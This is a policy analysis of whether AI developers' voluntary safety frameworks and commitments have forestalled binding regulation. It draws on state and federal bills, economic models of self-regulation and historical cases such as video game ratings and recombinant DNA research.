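# Voluntary AI safety frameworks as a means of forestalling binding regulation

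## What developers are accused of, and the terms needed to judge it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Since 2023 many of these companies have published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Many have also made voluntary commitments, which are promises that no statute requires them to make or keep, whether given alone or jointly with a government. Over the same years legislators in Brussels, Washington and several US states have worked on binding regulation, meaning duties in a statute or rule that a public authority or court can enforce.

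Critics charge that voluntary safety frameworks and commitments have held back binding regulation. They say that when a legislature considers a bill, developers and their trade associations (groups that companies fund to represent their industry) point to these documents and argue that the law is unnecessary or premature, or that developers already do what it would require. Developers reply that they have supported regulation.

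Each law sets its own threshold for the companies it covers. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several US state laws begin at 10^26 and apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such regimes by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

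### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve. All of them describe safeguards for deployment (the release of a model to users), some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

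A capability threshold describes an ability serious enough that the company promises extra protection once a model has it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it when it can give a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release.

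Companies do apply these thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding led to stronger safeguards.

But the developer controls every step. It writes the threshold, takes advice on the safeguards from a group of its own leaders, decides when a risk is small enough, and can change the policy. Two weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rewrite may make a policy stricter or laxer. Developers value the freedom to change the policy because it lets them keep pace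 with the technology, while critics object that the company can abandon its promise whenever it wants.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies in the White House fact sheet reproduced as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (AGORA is an online archive of AI policy documents). The full list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises:

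- to have insiders and outsiders attack the models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable
- to publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are suited for
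- to research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or its contemporaries.

The administration described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them in force until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The critics' complaint, then, is that a temporary measure took the place of the binding rules it was meant to precede.

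The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each would use the framework to name thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and set out what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed,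 provided they published their reasons.

Neither set of commitments penalizes a company for breaking its promises or gives a regulator the power to step in. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine credited them with "some measure of accountability" while binding rules made their way through the legislative process. General law still applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But a company that openly announces a change of policy before acting on it will usually have misled nobody. One important exception is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which obliges the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

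*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political theory of Mark Bovens: others can observe what the company does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The Seoul signatories promised to share a fair amount of information, except what would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, but they promised nothing about consequences.

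### The charge, stated exactly

The charge is that frontier developers, or associations speaking for them, forestall a proposed law by telling lawmakers that safety frameworks and voluntary commitments are reasons to oppose it. Forestalling a law means preventing, delaying or weakening one that would otherwise have passed, whether or not anyone intended that result.

The accusation combines a claim about what companies did with a claim about the consequences. Their conduct is easy to establish where they made their arguments in public letters or testimony, but the consequences are much harder to show. Many critics also claim that companies wrote the frameworks to deter legislation, which requires separate evidence of motive. Even if the whole accusation is true, a developer's position can still be right, because the public lost little when the bill failed if the developer's framework achieved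 what the bill was meant to achieve.

### Four arguments that critics run together

The sufficiency argument is that a law is unnecessary because developers already do what it would require. Anyone can check part of this against the companies' record, but the rest is a prediction that they will keep doing it when it becomes expensive. The argument is also odd because a company that already meets a standard should lose little when the standard becomes compulsory. A developer that objects anyway must be objecting to something else, perhaps the penalties, the paperwork or the loss of freedom to change course. CSIS attributes the industry's preference for light frameworks to this last concern, a wish to keep making its own decisions, and does not take it as proof that companies want less safety.

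The prematurity argument is that nobody yet knows good practice well enough to fix it in law. Its factual premise is reasonable, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar one, assuming that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still nascent. The paper nevertheless recommends that lawmakers begin by imposing high-level principles, have regulators closely monitor how companies comply, and probably move towards more specific rules over time. It does so partly because it also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. So a person can accept the premise and reject the conclusion. It is also hard to combine the prematurity and sufficiency arguments about the same duty, because a developer can hardly claim to follow good practice already if nobody knows what it is.

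A company that makes the equivalence argument accepts that there will be a law but asks that keeping an existing commitment or agreement count as complying with it. In the United States, the obvious candidates are voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CSIS lists five developers with agreements to let CAISI evaluate models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer might ask a legislature to treat that testing as fulfilling a statutory duty to test. In 2023, by contrast, the companies expected regulation to replace their commitments. Whether equivalence is harmless depends largely on who verifies the commitment and whether the company can change it after the law has passed.

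The last argument is about who should legislate. Many in the industry say only the federal government should, and they ask for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption can set a floor, which lets states require more than federal law does, or a ceiling, which does not. At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked for one "harmonized national approach" and warned that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

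Schruers's reported case doesn't depend on a safety framework. The CCIA's main number, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), is an estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. Someone can sincerely want a strict federal statute and no state ones, so the demand for a single national law falls under the charge when the person making it offers voluntary commitments to fill the gap left by the state laws. Critics understandably tend to treat the demand itself as part of the same strategy, because if Congress strikes down state laws and then passes nothing, only voluntary commitments remain.

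### Four outcomes

Opponents of a bill can prevent it from becoming law, or they can delay it by postponing its passage or the date it takes effect. The difference between preventing and delaying a law may be small in AI because the field moves so fast. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said of a proposal to suspend state laws for three years that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Weakening a bill is harder to see from outside, because a law still passes. CSIS describes how two bills lost a duty for developers to have third parties evaluate their models. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included this duty, but it met fierce opposition and legislators dropped it before the governor signed the bill. In California, the drafters of SB 53 added a similar duty in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Legislators can also keep the duties but cut the means of enforcing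 them. Pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders that an authority can impose before any damage has occurred, is especially important because without it a safety law mainly determines who pays after the damage.

The remaining outcome is codification, in which legislators require by law what developers had already promised or done voluntarily. This seems to be how frontier AI bills usually pass in American states. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concludes that the most demanding state bills won little support, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception because its SB 315 kept mandatory third-party evaluation.

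Critics and developers most often misunderstand each other over codification, the writing of voluntary commitments into law. When a company's promise to publish a framework becomes law, the company can no longer quietly withdraw it. The same law may also leave the public worse off, if legislators would have passed a stricter bill without the industry's own practice to copy. Codification therefore counts as forestalling only when a stronger law could realistically have passed, and that has to be argued case by case.

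### Telling intention from effect

The best evidence of a company's intention would be its internal papers, which outsiders rarely see. The next best is its lobbying letters. A letter in which a developer cites its framework as a reason for a legislator to reject a bill proves that the company used the framework to oppose that bill, but not that it wrote the framework to forestall regulation.

Critics most readily cite timing, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Schuett and colleagues note that the American commitments of 2023 came after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. A company hoping to head off legislation would have acted then, but so would a company giving in to a government that wanted something quickly. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it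 hosted in November 2023. A policy published at a government's request reveals little about the company's motives.

Judging whether the frameworks had an effect requires knowing what changed in the bill and why. An amendment that replaces a standard in the statute with the company's own framework would be strong evidence. The removal of audits from the New York and California bills is weaker evidence, because it shows that industry opposition can succeed but not that the frameworks persuaded anyone. The evidence is stronger when a governor or committee chair cites the companies' voluntary practice as a reason for holding back. But politicians choose which reasons to give, and it is more comfortable to say that companies already follow a practice than that they threatened to leave.

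The counterfactual is whether the law would have passed without the developers' argument. Utah's HB 286 shows why this needs checking. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Someone who looked only at the companies' frameworks and the bill's failure might have connected the two, but the White House's opposition is a more direct explanation.

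The opposite mistake is to assume that an attempt to influence legislation succeeded. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, in May 2026, and he signed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted state laws blocked. Because so many groups try to influence any one bill, most findings about whether a particular effort changed the outcome will be judgments of probability.

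### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer writes a framework to help its own engineers decide when a model needs better security. Two years later, a trade association quotes it to a senate committee as proof that no law is needed. The association quoted the framework to forestall regulation, though the developer didn't write it for that purpose. If the committee was persuaded, the effect is real. The charge then holds against the association, but it extends to the developer only if the developer approved the testimony or knew about it and let its name be used. Critics miss this distinction when they call frameworks lobbying documents without saying who is doing the lobbying.

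In the next case, a developer supports a law identical to its own framework. Anthropic did something close to this when it published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework while the main state bills were under discussion and offered it to legislators as a model for state, federal or international rules. CSIS places it, along with the Seoul commitments, among the lightest of the nine regimes it compared, and notes with surprise that it lacked measures to secure model weights. Under the definitions above, supporting such a law means supporting codification, which is not in itself forestalling. It would count as forestalling if the developer also opposed a stricter bill that had the votes, or if it wanted its version to be a federal ceiling. The judgment therefore depends on what other legislation was possible, and the developer's enthusiasm for its own proposal is not evidence of that.

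Lastly, a developer may oppose a bill without mentioning its own framework, arguing instead that the definitions are vague or the costs too high. The CCIA's veto request in Connecticut was of this sort, at least in the passage quoted by Broadband Breakfast, where the CCIA complained of a "fragmented regulatory environment". This is ordinary lobbying and falls outside the charge, even when it defeats the bill. However, a legislator who knows about the framework may vote against the bill because of it, even if nobody raised it. The framework has then helped to forestall a law, although the developer has not done what it is accused of.

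### Bills and laws

The dates below for the state and European laws come from CSIS. The dates for the federal measures come from Broadband Breakfast, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| Bill or law | Dates |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enactment: June 2024 |
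| California SB 1047 | Veto: September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passage: June 2025; signature: December 2025 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | Removal by the Senate: 1 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Signature: September 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Signature: 11 December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approval: by June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House discussion draft) | Publication: June 2026 |
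| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduction: 23 July 2026; outline of revised text: 19 November 2026 |

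## How a voluntary commitment can reduce the demand for law

A voluntary commitment can forestall a law only by changing what somebody does. Voters may stop asking for the law, campaigners may move to another cause, or officials may spend their limited time on other issues. Economists began to model this in the 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind. In their models, citizens must spend money, time and political effort to get a law passed, and a company's promise can make the law no longer worth that effort and money.

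### When citizens give up a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes a game with three steps. The firms in an industry first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see these cuts and decide whether to organise for a law. Organising takes time and money, because they have to find one another, raise funds, learn the subject and hire someone to make their case. If they organise, they and the firms compete to influence the government, and a law follows. If they don't, there is no law, and they are protected only by the firms' voluntary cuts.

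Write L for the value of the law to citizens, V for the value of the voluntary measures, and F for the cost of organising. (This simplifies the model, in which the content of the law depends on how the lobbying goes.) Citizens who campaign end up with L − F, and citizens who don't end up with V. They therefore campaign only if

L − F > V

and the firms can stop them by raising V until it equals L − F. The firms never need to match the law. They can fall short of it by as much as the campaign would cost.

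Whether citizens campaign for a law depends largely on F, the cost of organising. If organising costs more than the law is worth to them, they will never campaign, and firms don't need to offer anything. If organising is nearly free, firms would have to do almost everything the law requires to prevent a campaign, so they may as well wait for the law. Firms therefore use voluntary measures to head off a law when F is between these extremes. So a critic who believes that AI developers published safety frameworks to prevent legislation must also believe that legislation was a real prospect at the time.

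Firms that cut pollution voluntarily can deter citizens from campaigning for a law. The cuts make citizens better off even if they go on to campaign, but they help more without a law than with one, so citizens gain less from campaigning. A monopolist may similarly deter rivals by building an oversized factory, but this works by ensuring that any newcomer would lose money.

Maxwell and colleagues looked for this behaviour in data on releases of toxic chemicals. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in. Rising membership led firms to release less. This is decent evidence that firms respond to pressure, but it doesn't show that the reductions prevented any law. Membership is also an imperfect measure of the legislative threat, since people who join conservation groups may complain to firms directly or stop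 buying their products.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how firms, activists and a regulator interact over time. In the model, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, even without an active regulator. American companies also joined numerous voluntary climate programmes in the 1990s when no serious regulation was in prospect. Those programmes offered modest benefits, such as information about what other firms were doing. An AI developer might likewise publish a safety framework to reassure customers or keep its staff.

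### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 to citizens and costs them 30 to obtain, so campaigning for it would bring a net gain of 70. A frontier developer publishes a safety framework that citizens also value at 70, and they call off the campaign. To see what happens if the developer later changes its mind, suppose both the law and the framework would deliver their value evenly over ten years.

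| What happens | Protection | Campaign cost | Citizens end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens campaign and get the law | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Developer keeps a framework worth 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Citizens think the framework is worth 70, but it is worth 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Developer withdraws the framework after three years, too late for a law | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Developer withdraws it after three years, and citizens then get the law | 91 | 30 | 61 |

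If the developer keeps its promise, citizens are no worse off than they would be under the law, because the protection they give up is worth exactly what they save in campaign costs. The developer is better off, or it wouldn't have made the offer. This is the respectable economic case for self-regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a study of how corporate practices affect support for legislation, accepts that voluntary measures that crowd out law may do some good by reducing transaction costs, but adds that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on the company making a genuine effort.

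Even the favorable case shifts value from the public as a whole to the campaigners, who spend the 30 while everybody shares the 100. When the campaign stops, the campaigners keep their 30 and the public gives up 30 worth of protection, so people who would never have given money or gone to a hearing are worse off.

Citizens who overrate the framework lose 30, because they would have campaigned and ended with 70 if they had known it was worth 40. This can happen even if the developer never lied to them. OpenAI's promise to reduce risks sufficiently before release is worded so loosely that two honest people could value it very differently.

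Withdrawal is the worst outcome in the table. After three years citizens have received 21 and expect nothing more from the commitment. If they can still get a law, they spend 30 on a campaign and receive 70 over the remaining seven years, which leaves them only 9 short of where they would have been. If they can't, they finish 49 short. They may lose the chance to legislate because a sympathetic majority has lost an election, the campaign's staff have found other jobs, or Congress has stopped the states from acting.

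Citizens who foresee that a developer may abandon its framework will value the promise less. If they think there is an even chance that the developer will drop it at once, a framework that would be worth 70 if kept is worth 35 to them, and they campaign for regulation after all. A developer therefore has a reason to make its promise hard to break only if citizens are sceptical. If they trust it, it can keep its freedom to change course without political penalty. The Seoul signatories kept that freedom, so careful observers should have valued their promises less.

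All of this assumes that a campaign is sure to succeed. Let p be the chance that it does, and suppose that the developer keeps its framework even if citizens campaign and fail. Campaigning then offers a chance p of moving from V to L, so citizens do it only if

p(L − V) > F

If the campaign has an even chance of success, a framework worth only 40 is enough to stop it, because the expected gain from campaigning is then half of the remaining 60, which equals the campaign's cost. If the chance falls to 30 per cent, the developer need not offer anything. Most bills fail, so a framework worth well below the 70 in the first example may be enough to prevent one. But the less likely a bill was to pass anyway, the less a critic can blame the framework for its failure.

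### Bargaining with a government

Governments, rather than citizens, usually negotiate with AI developers, and governments obtained the main commitments of 2023 and 2024. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain over a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. An agreement lets the polluter choose the cheapest way to comply and saves the regulator administrative costs. But the polluter negotiates because a law may follow if the talks fail.

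*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), their article of the following year, finds that such agreements can be good or bad for environmental protection. Much depends on how strong the threat of regulation is and which side has more bargaining power.

In another invented example, suppose the law is still worth 100 to the public and would cost the developer 80. A voluntary agreement is more flexible, so the developer can provide the same protection for 60, or less protection at a proportionally lower cost. If the law has an even chance of passing, the developer expects to lose 40 by refusing to sign. It will therefore spend up to 40 on an agreement, enough to provide protection worth about 67. A government that cares only about protection will accept anything above 50, the value of an even chance of getting the law. The two sides therefore settle on protection worth between 50 and 67.

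If the law has a 90 percent chance of passing, the same calculation gives a range from 90 to 120. The agreement may then protect the public better than the law would have, because the developer spends on safety the money it would otherwise have spent complying with an inflexible rule.

A government with little hope of passing a bill may thus be right to accept modest promises. But in the model, the developer signs to avoid a law, and once the threat has gone it has no reason to keep spending unless someone can punish it or revive the threat. The White House kept the threat alive by calling its 2023 commitments a first step. That becomes difficult if officials and voters take the agreement as a sign that the problem is under control. Egorov and Harstad find a similar problem in their own model, where the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative expense but also leads to delays.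 A delay of a few years is harder to accept with AI than with a pollutant that does harm slowly.

### How many companies have to join

An industry has a free-rider problem that a single firm does not, because if voluntary measures keep a law away, every company benefits, including those that did nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study firms that must jointly meet an emissions reduction target or face a tax. They find that some of the firms still have an incentive to take part. Intuitively, if the group is only just big enough to meet the target, any member that left would bring the tax on itself as well as the others.

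Companies can forestall regulation more easily when they coordinate. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms that act together can prevent a campaign for regulation over a wider range of organising costs than firms that each decide alone. AI developers have plenty of opportunity to coordinate, through trade associations and joint pledges such as the White House and Seoul commitments.

But the comparison with pollution fails for the gravest AI risks. Emissions add up, so a firm that cuts more than its share can make up for one that cuts nothing. A single developer that releases a dangerous AI model without safeguards, however, could cause serious harm whatever the others had done. A framework that covers most of the industry may therefore provide far less of a law's protection than its coverage suggests. How much this matters politically depends on whether voters and officials notice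 which developers have not joined.

### What voters, activists and officials did in experiments

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the theory experimentally on people who might demand environmental regulation: voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of Audubon, an American bird conservation group. The experiments covered six environmental issues and examined how each group responded to voluntary programmes, in which companies restrain their own behaviour.

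Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. So people notice when companies haven't joined, at least when an experimenter points this out, and an industry with prominent holdouts gets less political benefit from its promises.

The result for officials is probably the most relevant to AI, because developers make their case to legislators and their staff far more than to the general public. The result for activists is more surprising, because one would expect people who care enough to join a conservation group to be the hardest to satisfy with partial measures.

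Malhotra thinks the mechanism extends beyond environmental issues. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, he said self-regulation may signal to citizens, activists and politicians that companies are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. One of his examples is the stock market's circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically and which he suggests may prevent a tax.

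By contrast, the two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* tested whether people want a practice made compulsory after companies have adopted it, and found that announcements by companies can increase support for legislation, although the effect differed with people's political orientation. Support might fall because the private sector seems to be managing, or rise because the companies' action alerts people to a problem that needs regulating.

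The two sets of findings are compatible. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether a modest voluntary programme reduces support for much stricter regulation, while the later studies were about laws that would require what companies were already doing. A company's example may well make people more willing to write the same practice into law but less interested in going further. For AI, that would mean more support for codifying existing practices and less for a bill with, say, compulsory outside audits. This would fit the pattern among American state bills, but so would several other explanations, including lobbying.

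No comparable experiment on AI safety frameworks seems to have been published, and there are reasons to expect a different result. People have known for decades that factories pollute, but many have never heard that an AI model might help a novice make a biological weapon. They might first learn of this danger from a safety framework that sets a threshold for it, and the announcement might then frighten more people than it reassures. But a senator who has attended several AI hearings already knows about the danger, and would learn from the framework only that somebody is dealing with it.

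Surveys also leave out most of what happens in a real legislative fight. A respondent gives an opinion in a few minutes, often without hearing from the other side, and faces no consequences for it. A legislator hears from the companies, their critics and perhaps the governor's office over several months, and then faces the consequences of the vote. The effect of a voluntary programme could be weakened by rebuttals or strengthened by repetition from professional lobbyists.

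### Commitments with penalties attached

The commitments in these models and experiments are useful to the public only as long as the company chooses to keep them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) reach a much more favorable conclusion about voluntary commitments in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, which models AI developers rather than polluters.

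Two developers race for a large prize. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and limit it to a speed of 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. A developer that skips precautions runs a risk, p_r, of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. If both finish together, they share the prize. The race is short, so the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way.

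Two reckless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones but lose their winnings with probability p_r. Recklessness is therefore better for the pair if s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1, that is, if p_r is below 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues set s at 1.5 in their main illustrations, so the threshold is a risk of one in three. Below that threshold, they consider skipping precautions better for both developers and regard penalties for it as over-regulation.

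When the risk is above 33 per cent, the two developers would do better if both were careful, but each is still tempted to cut corners because a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Developers give in to this temptation until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent, so races with a risk between 33 and 78 per cent need some form of governance. A regulator could penalise all risk-taking, but this would also slow the races in which speed does more good than harm. It could penalise risk-taking only in the dangerous races if it knew the risk in each, but it usually doesn't know this early in a technology's development.

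Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to commit to precautions before the race. The commitment stands only if both agree. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty. If a developer commits and then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down, though a rival that does so may lose some speed too. Developers willing to commit also stop taking precautions when the other side refuses, so refusing does not bring an easy win. The researchers then let successful strategies spread by imitation. Commitments with sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race they considered, and produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone.

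This result depends on the penalty for breach. If nobody could impose one, a developer could commit, wait for its rival to start taking precautions, and race ahead. Apart from anything it gave up to make the commitment, it would gain what a reckless developer gained against a careful one before there were commitments, so cheating would be worthwhile over the same middle range of risks. The White House and Seoul commitments are much closer to this version without penalties than to the one Han and colleagues recommend. California's SB 53 is closer to the recommended version because it makes a developer's framework enforceable. Anyone who cites the model against legislation has to explain who would impose the sanctions instead. Rivals could in principle, but in the model they do so by slowing the cheat down, and it isn't obvious how Anthropic or Google would do that to OpenAI.

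The model also leaves out harm to the public, whom most safety laws are meant to protect. A disaster wipes out only the reckless developer's winnings, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the model included harm to the public, the acceptable risk would be lower, and Han and colleagues could recommend leaving an uncommitted developer alone in fewer races.

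## Self-regulation and later law in six other industries

Historical evidence is needed to tell whether voluntary commitments have prevented laws in the way economic models suggest they might. In six American cases, an industry or profession promised to restrain itself under pressure from Congress, a federal agency or an alarmed public. The cases are recombinant DNA research, video games, cigarettes, online privacy, chemicals and auditing.

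### Recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists join together from different sources, often different species. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, when nobody knew whether altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments in a letter in *Science* and *Nature*, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate. The following February they met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. Individual scientists organised the meeting, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that the participants agreed researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match it as closely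 as possible to the estimated risk.

The purely voluntary stage lasted about two years. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines. These bound anyone doing NIH-funded research, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, and a laboratory that ignored them risked its grant. They did not bind companies that paid for their own research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a public hearing at which critics complained about this gap and about the lack of public representation. Roy Curtiss, who worked in the field, warned that people might think the scientists had a vested interest in the rules they were helping to write. The NIH published the guidelines along the lines the scientists had recommended.

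Several members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the rules to private laboratories, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new federal commission to regulate the research. None of the bills passed. Many biologists lobbied against them, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had supported the moratorium but later regretted it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his campaign against any legislation. Some places did legislate. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city.

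By 1982 the laboratory work had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the NIH committee that reviewed it had less and less to do. Regulators later dealt with the products, such as drugs and crops, mostly under existing statutes. Congress passed no law on the research, and no disaster followed. But the NIH had already been relaxing its guidelines for years without any known harm, which suggests that the danger was small. The scientists deserve credit for being cautious when they didn't know that, but their success is little evidence of how the same arrangement would have handled a real danger.

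### Video games

Congress threatened video game makers much more openly. On 9 December 1993 a coalition of more than 100 companies promised to develop a voluntary rating system, hoping to avoid a compulsory federal one. At a Senate hearing the same day, Joseph Lieberman warned them not to use ratings as a fig leaf, and Herbert Kohl told them, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will" (the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Executives Aren't Kidding Around With Ratings System*, 1993).

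Two months later the senators introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, which would have created a five-member commission to spend a year helping the industry develop voluntary ratings. If the commission then found the ratings adequate, it would report this to the President and close down. Otherwise it could make rules requiring manufacturers and shops to tell buyers about violence and sexual content. The bill would also have exempted the companies from antitrust law, which bars collusion between competitors, while they worked on a common system.

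The bill never came to a vote. In July 1994 the console makers introduced the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), whose trained panels would review the most extreme material in each game and assign the game to an age group. A company that hid material from the panel could be fined or barred from selling the game. Toys R Us and Wal-Mart, the two largest sellers, promised to stock only rated games, so a publisher that refused to take part would lose much of its market. The senators had said they would withdraw their bill if the industry policed itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994).

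Game companies quickly put ratings on their boxes but were slower to act on them. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the marketing of 118 games rated M, for players aged 17 and over, and found that companies had aimed 83 of them at children under 17. Companies had stated this aim explicitly in the marketing plans for 60 of the 83. The FTC also sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops alone, and they were able to buy an M-rated game 85 per cent of the time. The FTC called for sanctions within the industry and continued oversight by Congress in *Commission Calls for Additional Industry Steps to Improve Existing Rating Systems*. It did not recommend legislation, noting that the First Amendment limits government regulation of game content.

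The FTC continued to send children into shops to test whether they could buy M-rated games. In its 2005 survey of 406 stores in 43 states, 42 per cent of the children succeeded. National chains sold to 35 per cent of those who tried and local shops to 63 per cent. The overall figure was 20 per cent in 2009 and 13 per cent in 2010. It was 13 per cent again in 2012, the lowest rate of any entertainment industry the FTC tested.

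That is an impressive improvement, but it took sixteen years and came while the FTC was publishing the results and states were passing their own laws. California's law restricted the sale of violent games to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in 2011, partly because the industry's voluntary ratings already met much of the need. The FTC's test purchases supported this sufficiency argument.

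### Cigarettes

Tobacco companies made their first large public promise in January 1954, after research linking smoking to cancer frightened their customers. In "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" and promised to pay for research. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept these commitments. Congress wasn't close to regulating cigarettes then, so the promise was probably aimed more at smokers than at legislators. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades.

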